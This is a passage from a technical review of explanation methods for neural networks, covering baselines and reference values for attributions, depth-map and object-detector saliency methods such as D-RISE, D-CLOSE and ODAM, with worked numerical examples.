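*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 climate experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues that shows how much the baseline can matter. The network estimated the global mean temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4 °C instead of 0 °C, and they covered the tropics and subtropics broadly. With the average of 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, they explained what made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period, and land and the mid-latitude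 oceans stood out. With the year 2025 as the baseline, the difference to explain was only 0.3 °C, and all attributions were small. Each baseline is defensible, but a reader who saw only one of the maps would reach a different conclusion about what the network uses, depending on which map it was.

Clipping keeps the original baseline and replaces $g$ with $\max(0, g)$, as in the auction, or with $\min(0, g)$ when the prediction lies below the reference. It works only if the reference lies between the output at the baseline and the prediction. For example, a user can use clipping to explain a prediction of 12 metres against a reference of 20 if the distance network returns 30 metres for a black baseline image, but not if it returns 5.

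Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that clipping can introduce a bias, though they consider it smaller than the bias from a new baseline. For example, suppose two regions contribute 9 and 3 metres to an estimate of 12, their effects add, and the reference is 10. Neither region alone gets the estimate above 10, so the clipped function stays at zero until both are visible. Each region then gets 1 of the 2 metres above the reference, although one contributes three times as much as the other.

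### Changing the network

LRP works through the network's own neurons, so Letzgus and colleagues looked for ways to change those neurons to make the reference affect the explanation. Their first method retrains a copy of the network, $\hat g$, to predict $f(x) - \tilde y$ with squared error, using training examples in a chosen band around the reference. Shifting only the last bias would be the easiest way to fit this target, but it would leave the explanation unchanged, so the developer freezes that bias or penalises changes to it.

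The main weakness of the method is that it maps a retrained network, not the original. The retrained network may pick up a shortcut that the original did not use, or lose one that it did, and the map would then mislead anyone checking the original. Each new reference value also requires another round of training, for which the developer needs the training data.

A chemistry experiment by Letzgus and colleagues shows the benefit and the risk of changing the reference value. They used a network that predicts the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms. With a reference of zero, much of the relevance in a map of paracetamol fell on the atoms, and the different kinds of chemical bond were hard to tell apart. They then retrained the network using the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds as the reference. Double bonds and the aromatic ring now stood out, as a chemist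 would expect. But when the researchers stretched one bond in another molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46, although the two had almost the same average error on ordinary molecules (0.017 and 0.015).

The second method, restructuring, rewrites the last layers without any training, so that the function stays exactly the same. It requires a network that ends in a ReLU layer with activations $a_j$, followed by a linear layer with weights $w_j$. The subtraction of the reference moves from the output to these activations:

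$$y - \tilde y = \sum_j (a_j - \tilde a_j)\,w_j + b, \qquad \text{where } \sum_j \tilde a_j w_j = \tilde y$$

Many sets of $\tilde a_j$ satisfy the condition. Letzgus and colleagues choose one by "flooding", which sets $\tilde a_j = \max(0, a_j - t)$ and adjusts the level $t$ until the sum equals the reference. Each neuron keeps at most $t$ of its activation, so strongly active neurons, which tend to represent coarse effects, lose most of their influence while weakly active ones keep theirs.

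In the auction, a network can compute the maximum of two positive bids from three ReLU neurons, each with an output weight of ½:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^+ + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^+ + \tfrac12(x_2-x_1)^+$$

Here $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative values to zero. For bids of 1,100 and 900, the activations are 2,000, 200 and 0. The neuron for the sum supplies 1,000 of the price and the neuron for the difference supplies 100. With a reference of 1,000, the flooding level is $t = 100$, because ½ × 1,900 + ½ × 100 = 1,000. The two active neurons each keep an activation of 100, so each supplies 50 of the remaining 100. The share of the explanation that comes from the difference between the bids therefore rises from 100 of 1,100 to half.

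A final step makes the shifted neurons usable for LRP. With $\rho$ for the ReLU and $z$ for a neuron's input,

$$\rho(z) - \tilde a = \rho(z - \tilde a) + \rho(-z) - \rho(-z + \tilde a)$$

so three ordinary ReLU neurons replace each shifted one. The table works the auction through with the propagation rule that Letzgus and colleagues used in their tests. This rule, LRP-γ, gives positive weights extra influence when it divides relevance, here 3.5 times their normal size. The calculation leaves out bias terms.

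| Method | Higher bidder | Lower bidder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, reference 0 | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
| LRP, reference 0 | 681 | 419 | 1,100 |
| LRP minus 500 for each bidder | 181 | −81 | 100 |
| LRP scaled down to a total of 100 | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| LRP after restructuring | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Shapley, reference 1,000, clipped | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Restructuring comes close to the clipped Shapley values here, while simple scaling keeps the proportions of the old explanation. This closeness depends as much on the propagation rule as on the flooding. With the basic LRP rule, the restructured network would give the bidders 302.5 and −202.5.

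### Tests on small datasets and on faces

Letzgus and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets with between 4 and 13 inputs, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. One was an eight-bidder version of the auction, two were other synthetic problems, and two contained real data on diabetes patients and Boston house prices. For each dataset, they trained a network with 256 hidden neurons and explained its predictions relative to three reference values. They measured each method's squared error against Shapley values with clipping, scaled so that random attributions with the correct total would have an error of 1.

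On average, restructuring's error was more than 22% lower than scaling's, and retraining's was 17% lower. Restructuring's advantage ranged from about 15% on the auction data to 34% on one synthetic problem, but retraining came out ahead in six of the fifteen combinations of dataset and reference. Subtracting an equal share of the reference from every input did far worse than any other method, with errors of up to 47. Restructuring's errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, so its attributions still differed noticeably from the standard.

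These figures measure agreement with one particular standard. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the Shapley value as "one way of dividing the worth" of a game, and the division depends on the function that assigns a worth to each subset. The clipped function is a debatable choice. In the earlier case of two regions that add 9 and 3 metres, scaling gives 1.5 and 0.5, which preserves their true proportions, while the clipped Shapley values are 1 and 1. Under the benchmark, the scaled answer would be an error. Results for 13 inputs also don't show what happens with the 40,000 pixels of a small photograph, where exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute and neighbouring inputs are strongly related. The advantage of restructuring grew in networks with only 20 hidden neurons. Letzgus and colleagues suspect that larger networks spread a coarse effect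 over many weakly active neurons, and that flooding then wrongly treats this effect as fine detail.

They applied restructuring to photographs without a standard to compare the results against. The network estimated age from 200-by-200-pixel pictures of faces and was trained on about 20,000 of them. They explained its estimates for three people, aged 1, 50 and 96, against reference ages of 10, 40 and 80.

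For the 96-year-old, every part of the face contributed to the difference between the predicted age and a reference of 10 years. With a reference of 80 years, mainly the area around the eyes contributed. The 50-year-old's face had hardly any strong scores against a reference of 40 years, which Letzgus and colleagues interpreted as a lack of features unusual for that age. For the baby, the area around the eyes explained most of the difference from 10 years. As the reference age rose, the baby's hat became more important and seemed to push the estimate upwards. A second network, which only classified people as over or under 50, did not allow separate explanations for different reference ages.

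The age maps support the recommendation to choose a reference close to the prediction, since distant references highlighted nearly everything. They are weaker evidence about what the network had learned. Letzgus and colleagues suggested that the hat resembled white hair, but they did not test this by editing out the hat. Such interpretations often fail when someone checks them. Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Proven*, ran four image-editing tests of plausible causes of depth networks' errors, and only one supported the stated cause. The method also needed an adjustment for faces that look younger than the reference. Letzgus and colleagues flooded neurons with positive weights and neurons with negative weights by different amounts, using a ratio of four to one that they set by hand. In the driver's question, 12 metres against 20, the prediction is also below the reference.

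### A test with known equations

Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known, so they did not need a Shapley standard. The system is a simplified model of convection from 1963 with three variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Its state circles in one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny difference can determine which lobe comes next. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the three variables a short time ahead, and its predictions were almost perfect ($R^2$ = 0.9999).

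They then differentiated the original equations to find how strongly each starting variable affects each later one. Without using the trained network, they built three standards from these derivatives, one for each family of methods: the plain derivatives, the derivatives multiplied by the current state, and the derivatives accumulated along a path from the mean state.

| Method | What its scores are relative to | Result on Lorenz-63 |
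|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Nothing, since it measures the response to a small change | Closest to the plain derivatives |
| Input × gradient | An all-zero input | Closest to the state-weighted derivatives |
| LRP with the ε or γ rule | Roughly an all-zero input (ε), or one that reduces supporting inputs most (γ) | Correlation of 0.95 with input × gradient |
| LRP with the α1β0 rule | Supporting inputs reduced, opposing inputs left unchanged | Correlation of 0.68 with input × gradient |
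| Integrated gradients and Shapley | A baseline chosen by the user, here the mean state | Closest to the path-accumulated derivatives |

The magnitudes of the scores separated the families clearly. Excluding the α1β0 rule, they correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the standard for their own family and at 0.19 to 0.33 with the wrong standard. Signs alone separated the families less well, with agreement of 0.90 to 1.00 with the matching standard and 0.65 to 0.76 with another, because the Lorenz equations fix the sign of each derivative for all three standards. The separation was clearest when Higgs and colleagues compared magnitude and sign together. Scores from the gradient and input × gradient families were then almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02), but the correlation rose to as much as 0.35 when signs were ignored. A developer who tested integrated gradients against plain derivatives would therefore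 wrongly find it unreliable, because the two measure different things.

Letzgus and colleagues wrote that propagation methods such as LRP need no reference input. Higgs and colleagues agree that the user does not have to supply one, but argue that each propagation rule implies a reference. At every neuron, the rule determines how the inputs would have to change for the neuron's output to become zero. The basic rule moves all the inputs towards zero. The α1β0 rule moves only the inputs that support the output, so opposing inputs receive no relevance. Letzgus and colleagues used this rule in the convolutional layers of the age network, so opposing effects within those layers could not appear in the age maps.

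The meaning of zero depends on how the developer prepares the data. In the raw Lorenz variables, zero is a state the system never visits. After the usual standardisation, it is the average state, which is easier to defend, though the system may never reach that state either. In a photograph, zero means black unless the developer has subtracted an average colour.

The explanations agreed least with the equations in the stable parts of the lobes, where the network forecast best. Small errors do not grow there, so a network can predict well even if it has learned the wrong derivatives. An explanation could then describe the network's behaviour correctly and still differ from the equations. The Lorenz test is therefore better evidence of whether a network has learned the physics than of whether its maps are faithful. It also covers only three inputs, and most image problems have no equations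 to differentiate.

### Depth maps

When a network estimates a distance for every pixel, a user has to choose both which output pixels to explain and a reference value. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) considered saliency maps unsuitable for this task because one set of highlighted pixels cannot reasonably explain the predictions at all the other pixels. Explaining only a chosen set of output pixels removes part of this objection. *Disentangled Latent Transformer for Interpretable Monocular Height Estimation* (2022) applied integrated gradients to the sum of the predicted heights in a small square. The same approach is used for segmentation, with logits summed instead of heights.

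In *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation* (November 2025), Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues examined how much the choice of output pixels matters. They blacked out parts of 110 underwater photographs and recorded the changes in the depth maps from two general-purpose networks, Depth Anything v1 and v2. They averaged these changes over one output region at a time, such as all the fish, all the open water, or everything at a similar distance, and separated changes toward "nearer" from changes toward "farther".

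Maps for a region that ignored whether an influence raised or lowered the estimated distance resembled the map for the whole picture, with average cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93 (1 would mean identical patterns). For maps of only the influences that raised a region's estimated distance, the similarity fell to between 0.47 and 0.69. A map for the whole picture is therefore a poor guide to why a particular fish seems distant. Blacking out the water changed the estimates for fish and divers more than blacking out the fish or divers changed the estimate for the water.

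The reference in this study is a photograph with a black patch. A black patch in the shape of a fish still shows the fish's position and size, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of its colour and texture. Fischer and colleagues make this point themselves and add that the edges of the patches may have biased the results.

In *Shedding Light on Depth*, Cirillo, Schiavella and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to explain the mean predicted depth of the whole image, with a black image as the baseline. On PixelFormer, a large network, they changed the 1% of pixels with the highest scores, then the 1% with the lowest, and compared the damage to the depth map. When they turned the pixels black, changing the high-scoring ones did more damage in practically all of the 654 test images. When they used an adversarial change, which shifts pixels in the direction that harms the prediction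 most, changing the high-scoring ones did more damage in only 41% of the images. Scores computed against a black baseline measure nearly the same thing as the test that turns pixels black, which may explain part of the gap.

Neither group explained a depth relative to a distance chosen by the user, and this would be impossible with many depth networks. Ali and colleagues note that networks such as Depth Anything V2 predict relative depth, up to an unknown scale and shift. Many also output disparity, the reciprocal of distance, so equal contributions do not correspond to equal numbers of metres. If the scale is known, a rise of 0.01 in disparity reduces the predicted distance by about 1.3 metres for an object at 12 metres, but by more than 11 metres for an object at 40 metres.

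If the network predicts metres, the driver's question is manageable. The target is the mean distance over the pedestrian's 2,000 pixels, a set the user fixes in the original photograph, and the reference is 20 metres. Averaging is linear, so a developer can merge it into a final linear layer. If a ReLU layer comes just before that linear layer, the network has the single output and the layer structure that restructuring requires.

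## Explaining a whole detection by matching boxes: D-RISE

The detection of the left pedestrian consists of four box coordinates, a class and usually a confidence score. D-RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2020, explains all of these together. Like RISE, it covers random parts of the photograph. It then measures how closely the detector's output on each masked image matches the original detection. The method needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it also works on commercial detectors whose internals are secret.

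### From random masks to a map

The user describes the detection as a target vector $d_t$. It contains the box corners $L_t$, an objectness score of 1, and the class probabilities $P_t$, which are 1 for "person" and 0 for every other class.

D-RISE makes its masks the same way RISE does. For the street photograph, the program enlarges a random 16 × 16 grid to 442 × 442 pixels and cuts out a 416 × 416 window at a random position. Each cell is visible with probability $p = 0.5$ and covers a patch about 28 pixels wide.

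The detector then runs on every masked image. Each proposal $d_j$ that it produces gets a match score:

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities. It is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. The last factor is the proposal's objectness score, which the user leaves out for detectors such as Faster R-CNN that do not report one. The weight of mask $M_i$ is the highest match score among all the proposals on that masked image, and the map is the weighted sum of the masks:

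$$w_i = \max_j s(d_t, d_j), \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i$$

Suppose a mask covers the left pedestrian's legs, and Faster R-CNN produces two proposals nearby. One has an IoU of 0.8 with the original box and a cosine similarity of 0.9, so its match score is 0.72. The other has an IoU of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 1.0, so its match score is 0.5. The mask's weight is the higher score, 0.72, which the program adds to the map at every fully visible pixel. With YOLOv3, multiplying by objectness could reverse the order. Objectness scores of 0.6 and 0.9 would change the match scores to 0.43 and 0.45.

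Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks for most of their maps. This took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or roughly 14 and 34 milliseconds per masked image. The same detector runs can be reused for every detection in the photograph, because only the matching differs between the two pedestrians. The researchers chose the settings by weighing the amount of computation against how the maps looked.

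### Place and class in one number

Petsiuk and colleagues multiplied the factors so that the match score is high only when every factor is high. For example, a box in the right place with the wrong class scores low.

The product also doesn't show which factor fell. If covering the feet lowers the IoU to 0.7 and leaves the cosine at 1, the mask gets a weight of 0.7. If covering the face leaves the box where it was and lowers the cosine to 0.7, the weight is again 0.7. The feet and the face would then look equally important, although the feet support the position of the box and the face supports the class. Zhao and Chan made this objection when they proposed separate maps for the class and for each coordinate. A D-RISE user could recover part of the distinction by storing the factors of each winning proposal and making one map per factor. This would add little computation, since running the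 detector takes most of it.

Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the probabilities. A proposal with 0.6 for "person" and 0.3 for "bicycle" has a cosine of about 0.9 with the target, and so does one with 0.06 and 0.03. YOLOv3 computes each class probability separately, so a mask can lower all of them by the same factor without changing the cosine. Only the objectness score can then reflect the drop in confidence.

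Some detectors do not supply the list of class probabilities. The standard software for YOLOv8, a 2023 successor of YOLOv3, reports only the most likely class and a confidence for each box. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, had this problem with detectors for two robot workplaces, so they dropped the class factor and used IoU times confidence.

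A map made this way explains what the detector needs to put a confident box of any class in this place, so it can't show why the detector labelled the box "person". Suppose a mask covers the pedestrian's upper body, and the detector now reports a bicycle with a confidence of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.9. The mask gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, even though the detector no longer reports a person.

The class factor could have been kept. If each box comes with only one label, the cosine is 1 when the labels agree and 0 when they differ, so the user can ignore proposals with a different label. Andres and colleagues imposed this same condition in the measure they designed for testing the maps. The disadvantage of the condition is that the similarity drops to zero as soon as another class scores slightly higher than "person".

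### Missed objects and wrong labels

The target vector can also describe an object that the detector missed. In one photograph from Petsiuk and colleagues, the detector missed a backpack, but the map for the missing box highlighted the backpack's straps. They took this as a sign that the detector recognised the straps and lost the backpack in a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. A map that highlighted no relevant region would instead suggest that the detector had never learned the necessary features.

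The colours alone can't distinguish these cases, because some proposal always has the highest match score and a rescaled map always has a brightest spot. The user also needs the match score on the unmasked photograph. A score of 0.6 means that a good proposal existed and a filter probably removed it, while a score of 0.02 means that the map shows differences between nearly worthless matches.

To explain a wrong label or a badly placed box, Petsiuk and colleagues took the difference between the maps for the predicted box and the correct one. Both maps use the same masks and are linear in the mask weights, so if neither is rescaled first, their difference is itself a D-RISE map whose target is the difference between the two match scores. In one example, the detector had labelled a television as a microwave, and the difference map highlighted the surroundings. In another, the handle of an umbrella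 had stretched the box.

### The marker experiment

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows which pixels a saliency map should highlight. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore built a known flaw into a detector. In the COCO images, they put a blue dot on the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box and a yellow dot on the top right corner of every stop sign's box, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images for 50 epochs.

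On test images without dots, the detector's average precision was a relative 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs, but no lower for the other classes. The detector had come to rely on the dots, but it could still detect many hydrants and stop signs from other features.

The researchers then moved the dots. A blue dot some distance from a hydrant made the detector report a second hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map for this false detection highlighted the dot. A yellow dot made the detector label a blue sign as a stop sign. The map for this detection also highlighted the dot, but the map for the real stop sign in the same picture did not. Placing the dot inside a hydrant's box instead of on its corner made the predicted box narrower, so the dot affected the position as well as the class.

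Petsiuk and colleagues also cropped, aligned and averaged the maps for all detections of a class. The averages for hydrants and stop signs had a bright spot at the corner where the dot had been during training, which a developer could have noticed without knowing about the dots.

This is better evidence than most saliency examples offer, because the researchers planted the cause. It still consists mainly of a few pictures, chosen and interpreted after the fact, and such interpretations are uncertain. In one picture, the detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute the mistake to the shape of the hydrant's top in the main text, but to the blue dot in the figure caption.

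### Background and speckle

Some features of a D-RISE map come from the masking and not from the detector. Let $w$ be the match score for a random mask and $M(\lambda)$ the value of the mask at pixel $\lambda$, with mean $p$. By the definition of covariance,

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,M(\lambda)] = p\,\mathbb{E}[w] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(w, M(\lambda)\big)$$

RISE divides by $p$, while D-RISE leaves out this division, which only changes the scale. After dividing, and treating each pixel as either visible or hidden, the expected map is

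$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[w] + (1-p)\Big(\mathbb{E}[w \mid \lambda\ \text{visible}] - \mathbb{E}[w \mid \lambda\ \text{hidden}]\Big)$$

The first term is a constant background, which RISE maps also have, and here it is the average match score. The second term measures the pixel's effect.

The constant can dominate measures that add up the whole map. The left pedestrian's box covers 4,000 of the photograph's 173,056 pixels, or 2.3%. If the map is 0.6 inside the box and 0.4 elsewhere, only 3.4% of its total lies inside the box. Subtracting 0.4 from every pixel would raise this share to 100% without changing which area the map highlights.

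With a limited number of masks, the saliency map is speckled because some patches of road happen to be visible in more masks, or in masks with higher scores, than others. If the match score has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the speckle has a standard deviation of about 0.007 after 5,000 masks. This is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes 20,000 masks.

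Finer grids make the problem worse. Suppose that with a 16 × 16 grid, one patch of the pedestrian stands out from the background by 0.02, three times the speckle. Each cell of a 30 × 30 grid covers a little over a quarter of that area. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a cell stands out by less than 0.006, which is below the speckle. Restoring the threefold ratio would take about twelve times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 30 × 30 grids for some of their pictures and noted the extra speckles.

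*GeoXplain* (2026), which applied RISE to weather forecasting networks, measured how well maps from independent sets of masks agreed. The average correlation was 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. These figures fit the square-root rule almost exactly. If the rule continued to hold, 5,000 masks would give about 0.91. The test covered only nine cases, and a detector could behave differently.

### Mask size

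A patch 28 pixels wide suits the left pedestrian, whose box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, because it can hide the head and leave the legs visible. A distant pedestrian 15 pixels wide and 40 high would fit into one or two patches, so the map could only show a blob larger than the person. A bus 300 pixels wide and 200 high would cover more than 70 patches, and hiding any one of them might have so little effect that it could be lost in the speckle.

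Several groups have found that the best size depends on the object. In Zhao and Chan's examples, a 16 × 16 grid worked better for a baseball bat than for the person holding it. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) reports that small patches tend to give more precise maps for images with several objects of the same class. Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, got good results from D-RISE only after adjusting its settings to each object. Such adjustment requires more computation, because one set of detector runs can no longer be reused for every object in the photograph.

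### Switching to a neighbour

When people overlap, the maximum over proposals can switch to the wrong person. In the earlier example of a pedestrian close behind the left one, the match score stayed at 0.36 with the left pedestrian hidden. If the score is 0.9 whenever the left pedestrian is visible, and each person is hidden half the time, the map has these values:

| Region | Mean score when visible | Difference from the road |
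|---|---|---|
| Left pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pedestrian behind | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Empty road | 0.54 | 0 |

The map gives the person behind a higher value than the road, even though hiding that person never changes the score while the left pedestrian is visible. The target still has the highest value in this example. With many overlapping people, more boxes can match the target's box when the target is hidden, so the score drops less.

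Zhao and Chan tested D-RISE on CrowdHuman, which averages 22.6 people per image. They used the pointing game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of the map lies inside the right object. D-RISE scored 82.6% on COCO and 1.5% on CrowdHuman. They attributed the low score to CrowdHuman having a single class, which makes the class probabilities less useful for matching. With only one class score, the cosine is always 1, so it does not affect the match. If the detector also reports no objectness, only the IoU remains, and a low-confidence proposal in the right place counts as much as a confident one.

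A missing class factor is probably not the whole explanation. Andres and colleagues had no class factor either, and their pictures of a battery kit contained several identical batteries. D-RISE still scored 100% in the pointing game for individual batteries, while RISE, which made one map for the whole class, scored 1.4%. There were only seven pictures of the kit, but the results suggest that IoU and confidence can be enough when the objects lie apart.

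Switching alone also cannot explain a score of 1.5%, because pointing at a random person in an average CrowdHuman image would succeed about 4% of the time. The constant background and the speckle probably also contributed. On average, 95.3% of each map's saliency on people fell on people other than the target. A flat map would give almost the same figure, 95.6%, for 22.6 people with non-overlapping boxes of equal size.

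The maps were still somewhat useful. When Zhao and Chan showed people D-RISE maps of CrowdHuman images and asked them to draw a box around the detected person, 60.7% of the boxes were correct. A stray bright speckle can make a map fail the pointing game without misleading a person who looks at the whole map.

### Scores from half-hidden images

Each mask hides about half of the photograph, which makes the image unlike anything in the detector's training data. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that a mask applied after preprocessing fills the hidden areas with whatever colour zero represents at that stage, which is not necessarily black.

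The shapes of the areas a mask leaves visible can also affect a model's output. In the original RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues warned that a classifier might report a balloon when shown an oval piece of a picture on a plain background. The masks' smooth edges reduce this risk, but a detector trained to find outlines could still respond to the shapes of the visible areas.

Even without such effects, the map describes the detector's behaviour on partly hidden images. Suppose the detector finds the left pedestrian with a score of 1 whenever the head or the torso is visible, and 0 otherwise. If only the head is covered in the full photograph, the score stays at 1. With $p = 0.5$, however, the head gets a value of 1 and the road gets 0.75, because the masks often hide the torso too. With $p = 0.25$, the setting of Andres and colleagues, the head still gets 1 but the road gets only 0.44. The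 gap between them more than doubles, from 0.25 to 0.56, for the same detector and photograph. A bright region is therefore one that the detector can use when much of the picture is hidden, but the detector may not need it in the full photograph.

### Masks that follow the picture

Later methods kept the match score and changed the masks. D-CLOSE, which Truong and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides the photograph into superpixels, segments that follow edges in colour. It does this at five levels, from 150 large segments to 2,400 small ones, and uses 800 masks at each level. This should make the saliency map depend less on a single patch size.

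D-CLOSE also divides each pixel's total by its value in a density map, which records how much the masks actually left that pixel visible. This removes speckle caused by uneven coverage. In the earlier example with 5,000 masks, it would reduce the speckle from 0.007 to about 0.004.

The method then combines the maps $S_1$ to $S_5$ from the five levels:

$$A_1 = (S_1 + S_2)\,S_2, \qquad A_k = (A_{k-1} + S_{k+1})\,S_{k+1}\quad (k = 2, 3, 4)$$

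These multiplications increase contrast. If every level gives the pedestrian 0.6 and the road 0.4, the final values are 0.86 and 0.27. The pedestrian is then 3.2 times as bright as the road instead of 1.5 times, without any new evidence from the detector. The final values are no longer average match scores.

Truong and colleagues compared D-CLOSE with D-RISE on COCO, using the detector YOLOX. The share of the map inside the object's box rose from 11% with D-RISE to 35% with D-CLOSE. A combined insertion and deletion score, which measures how strongly the detection responds as pixels are restored or removed in the map's order, rose from 77% to 88%. The superpixels produced almost all of the improvement in this score but raised the share inside the box by only one percentage point. Combining the levels mostly raised the share inside the box, as one would expect from a step that mainly increases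 contrast.

D-CLOSE took 70 seconds per object on an Nvidia T4 with 4,000 masks, while D-RISE took 99 seconds with 5,000. D-CLOSE's maps also follow the outlines of objects more closely, but the segmentation algorithm finds those outlines in the picture before the detector runs, so a neat outline in the map is weak evidence that the detector used the object's shape.

D-MFPP, from Andres and colleagues, combines superpixel masks at several scales with their score of IoU times confidence. It resembles D-CLOSE without the density map and the final combination. With 500 masks, it scored 100% in the pointing game on pictures of a person working beside a robot arm, while D-RISE scored 91%. In a deletion test that tracked the individual object, D-MFPP also did better with 500 masks, but D-RISE did better with 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. Andres and colleagues explain that a superpixel can join important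 pixels to unimportant ones, and more masks cannot separate them. The differences are small for a test set of 18 pictures, and D-MFPP did worse in the deletion test with 1,000 masks than with 500.

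## Telling one object from others of its class in gradient maps

D-RISE needs thousands of detector runs. A user with access to the network's internals can instead compute the gradient of the left pedestrian's person score in a single backward pass. Grad-CAM turns this gradient into a map, but the map also highlights the pedestrian on the right.

### How averaging loses the object

Suppose a feature map that responds to people has an activation of 1 at one position on each of two pedestrians. The score comes from the proposal on the left, so its gradient is 1 at the left position and 0 at the right. Grad-CAM averages the gradient (1, 0) into a single weight of 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, which gives (0.5, 0.5) and makes both pedestrians equally bright. Multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position gives (1, 0) instead.

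Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, found this problem in a photograph of three boats. They used Grad-CAM to explain YOLOv2's detection of the right-most boat, and the map highlighted all three. Their alternative, DetGrad-CAM, leaves out the averaging:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\circ A^k\Big)$$

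Here $y$ is the confidence of one detection, and $\circ$ is position-by-position multiplication. DetGrad-CAM already contains the decisive change, and Zhao and Chan's later method, ODAM, adds one operation to it. Zhao and Chan nevertheless described the maps from the DetGrad-CAM work as specific to a class and not to an object.

### ODAM

ODAM smooths the gradient before the multiplication:

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Big)\circ A^k\Big)$$

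$Y$ is the target scalar, here the class score of one detection. $\Phi$ is a Gaussian blur whose width depends on the size of the predicted object in the feature map. Zhao and Chan added the blur because gradients at single positions are typically noisy.

In an example with a row of four cells, the left pedestrian covers the first two cells, the right pedestrian covers the last, and the activations are (1, 1, 0, 1). If the gradient is (0, 1, 0, 0), the map without smoothing is also (0, 1, 0, 0), which omits half of the left pedestrian. Blurring the gradient with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives a map of (¼, ½, 0, 0), which covers both of the left pedestrian's cells. A wider blur with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9 gives (2/9, 3/9, 0, 1/9). The right pedestrian's cell is now a third as bright as the brightest cell, although the score's gradient there is zero.

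The blur also weakens small cues. Suppose the gradient is 1 at five neighbouring cells on a pedestrian and at a single cell on a distant road sign. The wider blur leaves the middle of the pedestrian at 1 but reduces the sign to 1/3. A blur matched to the size of the predicted object therefore favours features of about that size, and can fade small but important context.

On the FCOS detector, ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per map, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about 3 minutes per image. The ODAM figure evidently excludes the time to run the detector. At that rate, separate ODAM maps for 20 objects in a photograph would add about 40 milliseconds. In another test, with Faster R-CNN on an older graphics processor, detection and map together took 0.21 seconds.

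### SSGrad-CAM and SSGrad-CAM++

Toshinori Yamauchi and Masayoshi Ishikawa introduced Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM, or SSGrad-CAM, in 2022. It keeps Grad-CAM's averaged weight $w_k$ for each feature map and multiplies the result by a space map $S_k$, which records where the gradient was strong:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k \circ S_k\Big), \qquad S_k = \frac{\left|\partial Y/\partial A^k\right|}{\max\left|\partial Y/\partial A^k\right|}$$

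With activations of (1, 1) and a gradient of (1, 0), the weight is 0.5 and the space map is (1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0), so only the left pedestrian remains.

SSGrad-CAM and ODAM differ more when the gradient changes sign between positions. For a gradient of (3, −1), the average is 1 and the space map is (1, 1/3), so SSGrad-CAM gives (1, 1/3). ODAM multiplies the activations directly by the gradient, which gives (3, −1), and the ReLU turns this into (3, 0). The space map uses absolute values, so it loses the sign at each position. SSGrad-CAM therefore counts the second position as support for the detection, although a stronger activation there would lower the score.

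Averaging the gradients over a feature map also makes a feature's weight depend on how much space it takes up. In a feature map with 100 positions, a gradient of 1 at four positions gives a weight of 0.04, while the same gradient at one position gives 0.01. Yamauchi (2024), in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, suggested that this is one reason SSGrad-CAM sometimes highlights only part of what matters. In his example, the map for a teddy bear highlighted only a small area near the nose.

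SSGrad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, as Grad-CAM++ does for classifiers:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big), \qquad \alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}\,M_{ij} + \sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}M_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

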